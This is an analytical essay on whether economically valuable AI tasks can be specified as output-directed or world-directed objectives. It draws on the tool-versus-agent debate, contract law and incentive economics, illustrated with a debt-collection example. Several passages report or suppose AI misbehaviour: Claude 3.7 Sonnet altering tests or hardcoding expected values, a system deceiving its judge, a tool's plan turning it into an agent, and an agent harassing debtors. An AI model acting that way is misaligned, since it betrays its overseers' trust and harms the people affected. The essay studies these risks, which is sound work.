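# Can economically valuable tasks be specified as objectives about outputs rather than outcomes?

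## Tools, agents and two kinds of objective

In machine learning, an objective is the quantity that designers train or instruct a system to maximize. Choosing one for paid work is awkward because what a human or AI worker delivers differs from the result the client wants. A client wants to win a case, for example, but the lawyer delivers a brief. An output-directed objective scores what the system delivers, using only what a judge (a person or another model) can see at delivery, while a world-directed objective scores what later happens in the world. Since at least 2011, people who study the risks of advanced AI have debated whether such systems will be tools that inform people or agents that act for them, a closely related question.

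### One invoice, three scores

Suppose a customer owes a small firm €8,000 and is sixty days late. The firm asks an AI system to help collect the money, and the system drafts a letter. The letter is a deliverable, a bounded piece of work that a person can accept, reject or use. Let x be the request (the instruction plus the invoice and past correspondence) and y the letter.

The simplest score, S(x, y), measures whether the letter is correct and polite. A clerk with a checklist can work it out in a minute from the sum, invoice number, bank details and tone, without knowing anything about the customer.

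A manager might ask more of the letter. The foresight score, V(x, y), is a judge's estimate, made at delivery, of how well things would go if the firm used the output. Write U for the value of what in fact happens later. V is then the judge's expectation of U:

V(x, y) = E[U | x, y used]

where the probabilities are the judge's own. Say the manager gives a mild letter a 60% chance of bringing in the full sum and otherwise expects nothing, so that V is €4,800. A harsher letter has a 75% chance, worth €6,000, but the manager also sees a one-in-five chance that it drives away a customer who would have brought in €10,000 of future profit. That takes off €2,000 and leaves €4,000. The mild letter has the higher V, although the harsh one is likelier to get the invoice paid.

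U takes weeks to settle and depends on much besides the letter, such as the customer's solvency and what the firm does next. Nobody observes all of U. The firm sees a bank balance or a ledger line marked "paid", each of which is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want.

Two changes to the story show why the foresight score, V, falls between S and U. If the customer goes bankrupt the day after the letter arrives, U drops, but S and V stay the same because the judge fixed both at delivery. If the manager learns before reading the draft that this customer has ignored six written reminders but always answers the phone, V drops, but S stays the same because the letter is still correct and civil. V is therefore an output-directed objective in its timing, since nothing that happens after delivery can change it, but its content is a claim about the world and is only as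 good as the judge's forecast.

Each score is also open to its own kind of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure in a way the designer did not want. A letter can pass every item on the clerk's checklist but be too bland for any debtor to answer, or it can impress the manager without persuading the customer. If the score is the ledger line, the range of unwanted methods is much wider and includes falsely threatening prosecution, calling forty times a day, and secretly editing the ledger.

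The difficulty of evaluation, however, favors objectives that can be checked quickly. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of research problems about accidents in machine learning, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) distinguished the problem of a wrong objective from the problem of an objective that takes too many resources to evaluate often. Civility is easy to check but isn't what the firm wants, whereas payment is close to what it wants but takes weeks to observe each time. A foresight score is appealing partly because it refers to the payment but is available the same afternoon.

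### Calculate and display, or calculate and execute

The vocabulary of tools and agents comes mainly from Holden Karnofsky. In 2012, when he was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, he wrote *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* to explain why GiveWell would not recommend that research group. The institute's staff expected a machine far more intelligent than people to maximise some utility function (a single measure of how good each outcome is). They thought the results would be disastrous unless that function matched human values. Karnofsky argued that the institute had assumed without justification that such a machine must be an agent.

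His model of the alternative was Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes the route changes the settings and looks again. The program gains nothing by tricking the driver. Karnofsky generalised this by describing two programs that both calculate which action would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The agent then executes that action. The tool displays the calculation, including the action, its likely intermediate outcomes, and other actions that would also give a high P. So an agent AI carries out actions itself in pursuit of an objective, while a tool AI computes and displays information and leaves action to people. In the invoice case, the agent sends the letter and the tool shows it to the manager. The post *Tools versus agents* gives a more extreme example,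 in which an AI asked to prevent human suffering finds two plans, killing everybody and curing all disease. If the system only displays its plans, a person has the chance to reject the one that kills everybody.

The year before, in an email exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and supporter of the institute, Karnofsky had written the idea as a few lines of code. The program in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) builds a utility function from what the user types, predicts the outcome of every possible action from a fixed body of data, scores each outcome, and reports the action with the highest score. This is a foresight score in which the machine does the scoring itself. A tool in this sense may reason about the world as thoroughly as any agent, but it has no instruction to carry out the highest-scoring action.

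Tallinn doubted that a predictor would remain only a tool, because anyone could turn it into a powerful agent by attaching a trivial "master" program that kept asking it questions and acting on the answers. His example was a loop that asks which packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky thought this conversion probably was easy. He replied that Google Maps does not drive a car unless someone connects the car to it, which no reasonable person would be tempted to do, and that he worried more about a greedy user who follows the tool's advice to gain power. The remark about temptation is less convincing now that driverless cars are on the roads. Karnofsky was using Google Maps as an analogy for a far more powerful system, but his argument still relied on people not wanting to automate the last step. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*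 argues that buyers want exactly that step automated.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute objected instead to the display step, the command at the end of Karnofsky's code to report the best action. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky (2012) pointed out that there are many possible reports, so the system needs some way to choose among them. One candidate is to choose the report that will most "increase the correspondence between the user's belief about relevant consequences and reality". This is an objective about the state of a person's mind after delivery, and it can be met in odd ways. A memo telling the manager that the customer will never pay may lead the manager to write off the debt, which makes the memo accurate. If reports are instead scored by how good the end result is, a false report that leads the reader to a good result beats a true one that leads to a worse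 result.

I think the objection succeeds against the claim that a tool has no objective worth worrying about, and it does less damage to the idea of an output-directed tool. A designer can score the display on whether it states the calculation correctly and legibly, which is an S, and stop there. But the exchange does show that tool against agent and output against world are separate distinctions. All four combinations exist, as the invoice makes plain:

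| | Output-directed objective | World-directed objective |
|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | Drafts a letter for the manager to send; the score is correctness and civility | Drafts a letter for the manager to send; training favours drafts that led past customers to pay |
| Agent AI | Looks up the account and sends the letter itself; the score is whether it followed the firm's procedure | Writes, phones and offers instalments; the score is whether the money arrives |

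### What the buyer wants, what the score measures, what the system pursues

Karnofsky's picture depended on a programmer writing the calculating step and the executing step as separate pieces of code. By September 2016, when he published *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, he had become less confident in this picture. He gave part of the reason in a longer companion document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal, may make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Both reinforcement learning and deep learning also make it hard to see what a system is calculating. He kept the tool idea but saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

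In the Google Maps example, what the buyer wants, what the designer trains or instructs the system to maximise, and what the trained system pursues are the same, but they can differ when nobody writes the calculation by hand. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) makes a similar distinction between the ideal specification, a hypothetical description that fits the designer's wishes exactly; the design specification, the proxy the designer actually builds in; and the revealed specification, how the system behaves in use. One of its examples is a résumé-screening program at Amazon. The company wanted to find strong candidates, but it trained the program on résumés of people it had hired before, which amounted to selecting candidates similar to past hires. The program learned to give lower ratings to résumés containing words such as "women's". It was a tool in Karnofsky's sense,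 since it only displayed ratings of one to five stars, but that did not fix the problem with its objective.

A trained system's acquired goal is what it in fact pursues, and several acquired goals can produce the same behaviour as long as conditions stay as they were in training. If the firm trains its letter-writer on one manager's foresight scores, the system might come to pursue the payment of invoices, that manager's approval, or nothing beyond producing text like the text that scored well. All three goals would produce the same letters during training, but different behaviour once a new manager with different tastes takes over or somebody gives the system write access to the ledger. Training therefore does not guarantee that a system's goal matches its score, whether the score is output-directed or world-directed.

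An instruction can name an outcome in the world even when the system's training scored only the quality of its text, as when a manager types "get this invoice paid." A judge can still score the response to this request x at delivery. The system might take the request as asking only for a letter, or it might try to get the invoice paid by whatever means it has. Its interpretation depends on the goal it has acquired and the permissions the firm has given it.

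### Actions, duration and breadth

An output-directed system need not be passive, though people often assume it is. To draft a good letter, the system may have to search the firm's email, query a company register and calculate late-payment interest, and a judge can still score the resulting draft. Karnofsky allowed even a tool to take a few simple, pre-set actions to gather data and to propose further data collection for people to approve. The judge may also count the record of the system's actions as part of y, and lower the score if the system read email it should not have read.

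The term also doesn't imply a short job. A system could spend a month auditing every unpaid invoice the firm has issued since its founding, with a judge scoring only the finished audit. A program trained on which subject lines brought in money has a world-directed objective, even if it picks a single subject line in a tenth of a second. Short tasks do limit how far ahead a system has reason to plan. Rohin Shah makes this point in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* about proposals, including Eric Drexler's, to replace one general agent with many bounded services. Shah observes that a service confined to short episodes no longer optimises over the long term, though it could still be goal-directed within each episode.

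Tallinn suspected that Karnofsky's imagined tool was safe only because it was too weak at something important, such as programming or predicting people, to count as general. Karnofsky disagreed. The tool he had in mind would predict at least as well as people in every domain and might design weapons or cures on request, but it would only report its results. Shah argues that an intelligent system need not pursue a goal, because one can write algorithms that select actions without rating their consequences. But he expects highly intelligent systems to be goal-directed by default, for reasons of economic efficiency.

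The safety case for output-directed objectives is that they give a system less to gain by affecting the world. If the score is the money in the bank, the system could raise it by influencing the customer, the customer's bank, the courts or the firm's own bookkeeper, or by preventing anyone from calling off the collection early. If the score is fixed when the letter reaches the manager, none of these actions changes it, so training gives the system less reason to attempt them. A foresight score still rewards misleading the judge, which makes the manager the person the system has most to gain by deceiving. The system may also acquire a goal that extends past delivery even where the objective does not. A commenter on Shah's post describes a stricter design, a question-answering system that never models the effects of its own answers and so could not set out to deceive anyone, and calls the problem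 of building one wide open. Ordinary output-directed training offers no such guarantee.

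## The argument that buyers want outcomes, so AI will be built to pursue them

A firm with an unpaid invoice has no use for a letter as such; it wants the money. From observations like this, several writers have drawn a prediction about the whole AI industry: developers will not stay with output-directed systems, because systems aimed at the result will outsell them. The argument has four premises:

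1. Buyers value AI for the changes it brings about in the world.
2. For many tasks, a system optimised for the change delivers more of it than a system whose output people then act on.
3. Competition makes developers build whichever system sells better.
4. A system optimised for changes in the world acquires goals about the world.

Together, these claims imply that the AI systems people pay most for will pursue states of the world, even if their designers would have preferred otherwise. The argument predicts two shifts, from tools to agents and from objectives about outputs to objectives about the world. Much of the evidence for it concerns only the first.

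### Surrogates for what people want

Branwen makes the demand claim most bluntly in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, writing that people and the free market want autonomous agents, and that "everything else is a surrogate or irrelevant loss function" (a loss function is the error score that training pushes down). He argues that people want to find one particular photo rather than get a low error rate on ImageNet, a standard test of image labelling. Likewise, traders want profit rather than good advice about a stock, and drivers would rather arrive without driving than get directions from Google Maps. In each case, a system that only produces the output leaves the buyer with more to do to get the result.

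Buyers do want outcomes, but that doesn't determine what makers should score a product on. People buy drills to make holes, yet manufacturers test them for torque and battery life. A translator's client may want to close a foreign deal, but still judges the translation on its quality. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which examines the incentives to build agents, lists translation, protein classification and predicting human responses among tasks that don't seem to require a system to plan towards goals, at least at the performance levels of the time. Buyers' demand for outcomes is therefore a reason to build AI that pursues them only where aiming the system at the outcome achieves more of it than aiming at the output.

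### What an agent adds

Branwen argues that it usually will, partly because people are slow and make mistakes. If a human overseer takes up half the time of each decision in high-frequency trading, improving the program can at most double the speed of decisions (an instance of Amdahl's law). People also stop being useful checks. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later players mostly picked among the program's suggestions. By around 2007, on Branwen's account, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick.

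He also offers a short proof, which he calls trivial. An agent can do anything a tool can, because it can decline to take any action except communicating. Where actions don't help, it behaves as a tool and does equally well, and where they do help, it does better. Write T for the set of behaviours open to a tool, A for the set open to an agent, and J for whatever quantity training maximises. Since A contains T,

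max J over A ≥ max J over T

Branwen's proof assumes that the system has enough data to learn where actions don't help and to stop acting there. It also assumes a long enough horizon to recover what the system loses through exploration, which means trying actions whose effects it doesn't yet know. Suppose phoning debtors adds €30 per invoice once a system knows when to phone, but the system must first try it on 300 invoices and lose €20 on each through badly judged calls. It would then need another 200 invoices to recover the €6,000. A collection agency might handle that many in a day, but a firm with twelve overdue invoices a year would need 25 years just to finish the trials. A software vendor that pools records from thousands of such firms could meet both assumptions, so the proof applies better to large vendors than to any one small buyer.

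A larger gap in the proof is that it concerns J, the score, while a buyer cares about U, the value of what happens. In the €8,000 invoice example, suppose that only an agent can follow the harsh letter with forty calls a day, and that doing so raises the chance of payment to 90% but has a 50% chance of losing the customer and the €10,000 of future profit.

| Method | Expected payment | Expected value to the firm |
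|---|---|---|
| Mild letter | €4,800 | €4,800 |
| Harsh letter | €6,000 | €4,000 |
| Harsh letter and forty calls a day | €7,200 | €2,200 |

If J is the expected payment, the tool picks the harsh letter and the agent picks the calls. The agent scores higher, as the proof requires, but leaves the firm €1,800 worse off. If J is instead the manager's foresight score, the agent sends the mild letter and only matches the tool. More freedom to act helps the buyer only as far as the score tracks what the buyer values. The proof also compares the actions available to each system, not their objectives. An agent scored on whether it followed the firm's procedure has the larger set of behaviours too, so the proof supports moving from advising to acting but gives no reason to score the system on later results.

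Evidence from actual debt collection is mixed. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied calls to consumers who had fallen behind on loans, using a randomised experiment and a regression discontinuity (a comparison of cases just either side of a cut-off). AI callers were substantially less effective than human ones. Bringing in humans six days after the missed payment closed much of the gap, but a year later the borrowers first called by AI had repaid 1% less of the original late payment and were more likely to miss later ones. The paper dates from March 2025 and the calls are older, so better voice systems may have narrowed the difference. Zhou and Wang (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Debt Collection*, ran a randomised field experiment in the Netherlands and found that repayment was higher, with fewer calls, when an algorithm made the calling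 decisions than when human officers did. Part of the algorithm's advantage came from predictive signals in notes that human collectors had written. A firm could let software make the calling decisions and leave the talking to people. However, both experiments compare machines with people, and testing the premise requires comparing two training objectives.

Branwen separately claims that agents learn better. A system that can choose what to attend to, how long to compute and which examples to request learns more from its data than one that can't. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, reached professional level by predicting moves in human games and superhuman level by playing itself. Most of these choices happen inside a computation or its training, and none of them requires an objective about later events in the outside world. The computer scientist Boaz Barak doubts that acting supplies much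 of the intelligence of language models. He estimates that prediction on fixed text used 99.9% of the computation in a model like GPT-3.5, an early example of such models, and that a small amount of further training turned the result into a chatbot. But he doesn't claim that people could get the same economic benefits from tools alone, and he doesn't dispute that developers will build agents. He disagrees with Branwen about how a system becomes intelligent, and the argument about demand doesn't depend on that.

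### The plan that turns a tool into an agent

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, argues in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool's own output could create the same pressure. In his example, a person asks a tool for the best realistic plan to achieve some goal with the resources at hand. Those resources include the AI itself, which is clever and might be able to improve itself. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and the plan gets better as the tool gets smarter. A plan could have this effect without stating it, either as a side effect of a complicated scheme or by leading people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice. In the invoice example, such a plan would look ordinary. If the firm asks for the cheapest way to collect everything it is owed this year, a sensible answer is to give the system access to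 the firm's mailbox and phone line and the authority to offer instalments.

A commenter on the post objected that a tool told to do some finite thing "and stop" would not create an agent that carries on. The reply was that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop does not limit what the plan contains. That seems right, but the argument still depends on what the ranking measures. A score based only on how fully the plan achieves the goal will favour handing over the phone line, though a foresight score from a manager who also counts the risk of forty calls a day may not. Armstrong goes further and says the tool would be "motivated" to become an agent. His premises don't establish this, since a plan's high rank results from a calculation and a person still has to adopt the plan.

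People may adopt such plans willingly. Another commenter asked how anyone would stop a tool from becoming more of an agent when each small addition seems like a good idea at the time. This version of the argument requires only a series of reasonable purchasing decisions, not a superhuman planner.

### What developers have built

Like Shah, others expect economics to favour goal-directed systems even if intelligence doesn't require them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that this is because a system that carries out complex plans can substitute for human labour. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) identifies pressure to reduce human oversight as a driver of autonomy.

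Carlsmith separates three incentives to build AI that plans, and buyers' demand for agents is only one of them. Planning with a model of the world is useful for much of what people want done, such as launching products or running experiments. Planners may also be the cheapest systems to build with available techniques, even for a job that doesn't need one. Similarly, if flammable wood is the only cheap material, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, although buyers would pay as much or more for fire-resistant ones. Finally, planning may emerge in sophisticated systems whether or not anybody aimed for it. He weighs these incentives against the advantages of specialised systems and the possibility that the risks will lead developers to choose other designs. He also notes the poor track record of claims that AI will need some ability because humans use it for the same task.

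Developers advertise agents, but their announcements are weak evidence of what customers do. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who expected that the first agents might "join the workforce" in 2025. It also cites Microsoft's developer conference that year, whose theme was the "age of AI agents".

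A better measure is a count of the software functions that agents use to reach the outside world, such as one that reads a database or one that sends an email. Programmers call these functions "tools", a usage unrelated to tool AI. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected public servers built on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI systems to other software. Of 73,338 candidates, 19,388 were genuine servers with clearly defined tools, and they offered 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted the tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that change something outside the agent. As a check, fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled a hundred tools, and they agreed with roughly 80% of the model's labels. To estimate use, Stein matched 3,854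 of the servers to monthly download counts.

| Share of downloads | November 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that act, all servers | 27% | 65% |
| Tools that act, registered companies' servers | 21% | 71% |
| General-purpose tools, such as browser control | 41% | 50% |

Only 36% of the published tools act on anything, so people install the tools that do disproportionately often. General tools for operating a browser or a computer drove most of the rise. The paper acknowledges that its figures count installations rather than uses, are based on the assumption that each installation uses every tool on the server, and leave out connectors built into chatbots. Software work accounts for about 90% of the downloads, so they may mostly show what developers are trying out.

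Even at face value, the study is evidence only that people let AI act more often. It doesn't measure what the systems are scored on. The study counts a function that edits files as an action, but a coding agent that edits files until a set of tests passes still has an output-directed objective, because a judge can run the tests at delivery. A system's objective can also shift from outputs to outcomes without any new permission to act. Branwen argues that Google surely runs constant experiments on users of Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, to increase usage. Drivers follow its routes, the traffic changes, and Google collects the resulting data. In his view, this turns a product designed as a tool into something close to an agent with a hidden reward. He infers the experiments and doesn't document them; YouTube's change to its recommendation algorithm is a clearer case.

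Liability and the harm errors can do slow the trend. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents restrict them, typically to at most ten steps before a person intervenes. In high-stakes occupations, the public tools mostly handle the safer parts of the job. Medical tools, for example, process images but don't authorise prescriptions. Payments are an exception, as the number of servers that can execute them rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Branwen accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and correlated failures may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he thinks the pressure will remain.

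Demand for outcome-seeking AI may also stop short of the most extreme systems. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines a scale of agency that runs from a thermostat to a system that seizes every worthwhile opportunity to keep a room at 68 degrees, including buying up research and building a mining empire. If systems near the far end tend to produce results their owners didn't expect, buyers will prefer less agentic ones. She notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. She also expects the market to settle on more agency than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on outsiders. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) draws a related conclusion from the work of the economist Daron Acemoglu and his co-authors, who argue that market failures can distort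 the direction of technology and that the AI industry's incentives favour replacing people over complementing them. Liability law makes the seller or user pay for harm to others. If debtors can't sue over the forty calls, the firm has to consider only the customers it loses.

### From the score to the goal

The last premise is that if developers train a debt-collection system on whether invoices get paid, the system will come to have goals about the world. The best case for this premise starts from long tasks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), drawing on Soares, defines agency by behaviour. A chess program shows agency by moving towards checkmate whatever the opponent does, whether or not it has feelings about winning. Soares applies the same test to long, unpredictable projects. A year of debt collection will involve dead phone numbers, disputed bills and customers who have moved abroad. A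 system that switches to a different aim after each obstacle will fail, so one that succeeds must keep returning to the same target. Soares means only this by "wanting", so a buyer who pays for a system that can do long tasks also gets one that wants things in his sense.

But Soares adds that the AI's goal need not be the one the trainers rewarded. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but people acquired a taste for good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. These used to go along with having descendants, and people later invented contraception. Premise 4 should therefore say only that training for results over long tasks produces some goal, which may or may not be about the rewarded result. This is worse for the buyer, and the market argument alone gives no reason to expect buyers to notice the problem before they pay.

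Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. One of their examples is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its developer, Anthropic, reported that the model occasionally returned the expected test values instead of writing a general solution, or altered the tests. A judge can check at delivery whether code passes a set of tests. The behaviour was therefore reward hacking on an output-directed score, and a rule limiting developers to such scores would not have prevented it. Although the example is good evidence that systems do things nobody asked for, it is poor evidence that world-directed training causes this.

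Premise 4 also leaves open how far an acquired goal extends beyond the task at hand. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a work on legal liability, treats AI agents as systems that already pursue states of affairs, such as completing a coding task, planning an event or optimising a network. A coding task ends when the code works. Carlsmith similarly distinguishes episodic from open-ended planning. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan moves, counts as a planner, but a system can plan when given a task without having an objective that persists between tasks. Grace gives the example of a person who cares most about winning their current timed chess game, and so has no reason to spend time during it gathering resources for better chess later.

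She also doubts that a system must plan to be useful. She imagines one made of a huge number of fixed responses (if the body is in the hallway, move north) that reliably tidies a house, though no part of it searches for new ways to tidy or makes it more single-minded. Soares's point about obstacles is the natural reply, since fixed responses fail when something happens that the designer did not foresee. So the disagreement is about how much of the work people will pay for is like handling a year of disputed debts, which brings many surprises, rather than tidying a familiar house, which brings few.

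A firm could also get goal-directed results from systems that individually lack the goal. Carlsmith describes using several systems to automate a chief executive's long-term planning. One predicts how a plan would affect earnings, another generates plans that the first would rate highly, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would call a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into sub-tasks. None of these systems needs to have the goal of raising long-term earnings, but together they pursue it. People could do some of the steps, including the legal check, and Carlsmith thinks this could be a useful restraint. He also thinks it plausible that firms will automate those steps once people become the slowest part of the process.

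## What buyers of work pay for: effort, deliverables or results

Buyers can value work for its results and still pay for effort or deliverables. A patient who wants a working knee usually pays the surgeon whether or not the knee works afterwards. People have bought skilled work for centuries and could have insisted on paying only for results, so their contracts are a test of how far demand for outcomes decides the terms of work.

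### What a professional promises

French law distinguishes an *obligation de résultat* (duty of result), under which the supplier guarantees a specific result, from an *obligation de moyens* (duty of means), under which the supplier promises only to take proper care in pursuing one. The journal article *The Distinction between Obligations de Résultat and Obligations de Moyens* traces the distinction to the scholar Demogue at the start of the twentieth century. Courts then developed it case by case, and the 2016 reform of French contract law left it out of the civil code.

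The distinction matters most when a disappointed client wants to sue. *Les obligations*, a French teaching text, gives the example of a doctor, who must use every possible means to cure a patient but doesn't guarantee a cure. A patient who thinks the doctor did too little has to prove the fault. Lawyers owe the same kind of duty when they defend clients. When a member of the French parliament asked whether the state should guarantee the results of medicine and not only the means, the government's answer, published by the Assemblée nationale, restated that a doctor's contractual liability rests on a duty of means. The code of medical ethics also defines the duty by the doctor's conduct. In the translation in Petroff Law Firm's *Article R4127-32 of the French Public Health Code*, the doctor promises care that is "conscientious, dedicated and based on acquired scientific data".

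International business contracts often use the same division. The Principles of International Commercial Contracts (UNIDROIT, 2016) are model rules published by an intergovernmental institute for private law. Under article 5.1.4, a party with a duty to achieve a specific result must achieve it, while a party with a duty of best efforts must do what "a reasonable person of the same kind" would do in the same circumstances. The official comment, available on the Unilex database, gives the example of two distributors. One promises 15,000 sales in a year and makes 13,000. Unless some event excuses the shortfall, it has broken its promise, however hard it tried. The other promises its best efforts to expand sales, so it must advertise, visit customers and provide proper service, but it has no quota to meet.

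Article 5.1.5 lists factors that help decide which duty the supplier owes when a contract is unclear, including the wording, the price and other terms, the normal risk of failure, and the other party's influence over the work. In the comment's examples, nobody can expect a space agency to guarantee a satellite launch when 22% of past launches failed, but a seller who promises 20 tons of steel on 30 June must deliver them. A company that teaches a client's engineers a new chemical process can't promise they will master it, since that depends partly on whether they attend and pay attention.

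Doctors and most lawyers owe a duty of means because their results are subject to risk and to the influence of the patient or client. Recovery depends on the illness and on whether the patient takes the medicine, and a lawsuit depends on the facts, the judge and the opponent. But one contract can include both a duty of means and a duty of result. A firm that repairs a machine may owe best efforts on the repair in general and a specific result in replacing certain parts. Similarly, a lawyer can promise to file an appeal on time without promising to win it.

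A "result" in the legal sense can also be a deliverable. A buyer can weigh the steel on arrival, so an output-directed objective would fully capture that promise. Meeting the sales quota depends on what thousands of customers do over a year, so an objective that matched it would be world-directed. Under a duty of best efforts, a court examines the supplier's conduct, much as a judge scoring an AI system can count the record of its actions as part of its output. On this evidence, people buy a great deal of valuable work without making the supplier responsible for what happens in the world. Results still matter indirectly, because a surgeon whose patients do badly gets fewer patients.

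### Fees that depend on winning

Some clients do pay by result. Under a contingency fee, a lawyer takes an agreed share of the money the client recovers and earns no fee if the client recovers nothing. Rule 1.5 of the American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct* allows such fees if the client signs a written agreement that sets out the percentages and expenses. It also lists "the results obtained" among the factors for judging whether any fee is reasonable, alongside time, labour and skill.

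The rule forbids lawyers from charging contingency fees for defending a person accused of a crime. It also forbids fees in family cases that depend on securing a divorce or on the amount of alimony, support or property settlement. LawShelf, a legal education site, attributes the second ban to concern that a stake in the settlement would give the lawyer an improper incentive. For example, a lawyer paid only if the couple divorces earns nothing if they reconcile. Similarly, a defence lawyer paid only on acquittal has a reason to advise against a good plea bargain. In these cases, the result that is easy to write into a contract can differ from the result that is good for the client.

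Even under a contingency fee, a lawyer doesn't usually promise to win. A lawyer who loses after careful work gets no fee but hasn't broken the contract. The UNIDROIT comment, however, treats a price that depends on success as one of several possible clues to a duty of result.

### Why paying for results costs more

Buyers rarely pay purely by result, and economists explain this partly by the effect of luck on results. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) analyses a client who sees the result but not the supplier's effort. Paying for the result gives the supplier a reason to work hard, but it also makes the supplier's income depend on chance, and a supplier who dislikes risk charges extra for that.

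Suppose the firm with the €8,000 invoice hires a freelance collector who would do the job carefully for a guaranteed €900, and careful work brings in the money 60% of the time. The collector dislikes risk, which can be modelled simply by valuing a sum w at √w. The guaranteed €900 is then worth 30 units, so the collector will accept another deal only if it averages at least 30 units. If the firm pays only on success, the lowest fee the collector will accept satisfies 0.6 × √w = 30, which gives €2,500. The firm pays that fee 60% of the time, so its average cost is €1,500, which is €600 more for the same work.

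This extra €600 is the risk premium. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, so for this collector

risk premium = p(1 − p)s²

where p is the chance of success and s is the difference, in units of value, between success and failure. Halving s cuts the premium to a quarter.

| Terms | Fee if the customer pays | Fee if not | Average cost | Risk premium |
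|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | €900 | €900 | €900 | €0 |
| Partly by result | €1,600 | €225 | €1,050 | €150 |
| Wholly by result | €2,500 | €0 | €1,500 | €600 |

The premium may be worth paying, because the firm would lose an average of €1,200 if the collector worked less hard on a flat fee and the chance of payment fell to 45%. The firm could instead keep the flat fee and check the collector's call log. Holmström showed that a client can improve the contract by using any signal that carries information about effort beyond what the result shows. This is one reason to pay for logged hours or inspected drafts.

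The premium also depends on how many cases the supplier handles. An agency with a hundred similar, independent invoices would need barely more than €1,500 per paid invoice, which already covers the cost of failures, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out. A company whose AI answers millions of customer questions can spread its risk even more widely, unless many failures have a common cause, such as a software fault. Luck is therefore a weaker reason for AI vendors to avoid payment by result than for a lawyer with five cases.

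Spreading the risk of bad luck doesn't help when the measure leaves out part of the work. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied suppliers who do several tasks when the client can measure only some of them. Strong rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the others. For example, teachers paid by test scores could neglect their students' curiosity and creative thinking. So a flat wage can be better even if the client can measure one task perfectly. In the invoice case, a collector who earns a commission on payments has no reason to spend time keeping the customer friendly.

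George Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) covers a related problem, in which a supplier's actions affect the measure that sets its pay and the client's interests differently. A commission on payments encourages the harsh letter and the forty calls a day, which each raised the expected payment but left the firm worse off. An agency with a thousand invoices would drive away customers on all of them. Baker concluded that the less closely an action's effect on the measure matches its effect on the client's interests, the less pay should depend on the measure.

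### How companies sell AI by result

Pay-per-result pricing for AI is most established in customer support, where sellers charge for each "resolution". Their definitions differ.

| Product | Price | Event that triggers the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Intercom's Fin, support | $0.99 | Fin answers and the customer asks for no more help |
| Intercom's Fin, sales | $9.99 | A prospect meets the buyer's criteria and Fin routes them onward |
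| Zendesk | About $1.20–1.50 on committed volume | Zendesk's own AI model confirms a resolution within 72 hours |
| Salesforce's Help Agent | $2 | At least two turns of messages and no explicitly negative final feedback; also either no transfer to a person or explicitly positive feedback |
| HubSpot, support | $0.50 | The conversation ends without a transfer to a person |
| HubSpot, sales | $1 | The agent recommends a lead |

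According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom's pricing page, a customer who gets an answer and leaves in frustration without asking for help counts as an "assumed resolution". On Fin's own site, the waiting period before a resolution is assumed is 24 hours of silence after the last answer. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for help. It charges nothing extra if a shopper buys a recommended product, and the $9.99 fee for a lead doesn't depend on whether the lead becomes a customer. Intercom has also widened the billed unit from "resolutions" to "outcomes", which include some planned transfers to human staff.

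Buyers have disputed these definitions. In a 2025 post on Intercom's forum, *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, the user bosbeest complained about charges for wrong answers that staff had corrected before the customer could ask for a person. Intercom had told buyers at an event that a staff reply would prevent the charge. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, on the same forum, a company representative withdrew that statement and said the charge applies unless the customer asks for more help.

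Zendesk uses a model to review conversations and try to separate satisfied customers from those who just stopped replying. An earlier Zendesk help page describes a 72-hour wait for inactivity and an AI check that the answer was relevant. In May 2026, the company announced that it would bill only for verified resolutions. TechRadar relayed its claim that the verification is independent, although Zendesk owns the model that does it. The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice* imagines a furniture shopper who gives up on the chat and buys from a competitor. Neither the shopper's silence nor the transcript would reliably show that the seller lost the sale. A model that reviews the transcript is scoring the output, so the buyer pays for a judgment about the conversation rather than for the customer's continued business.

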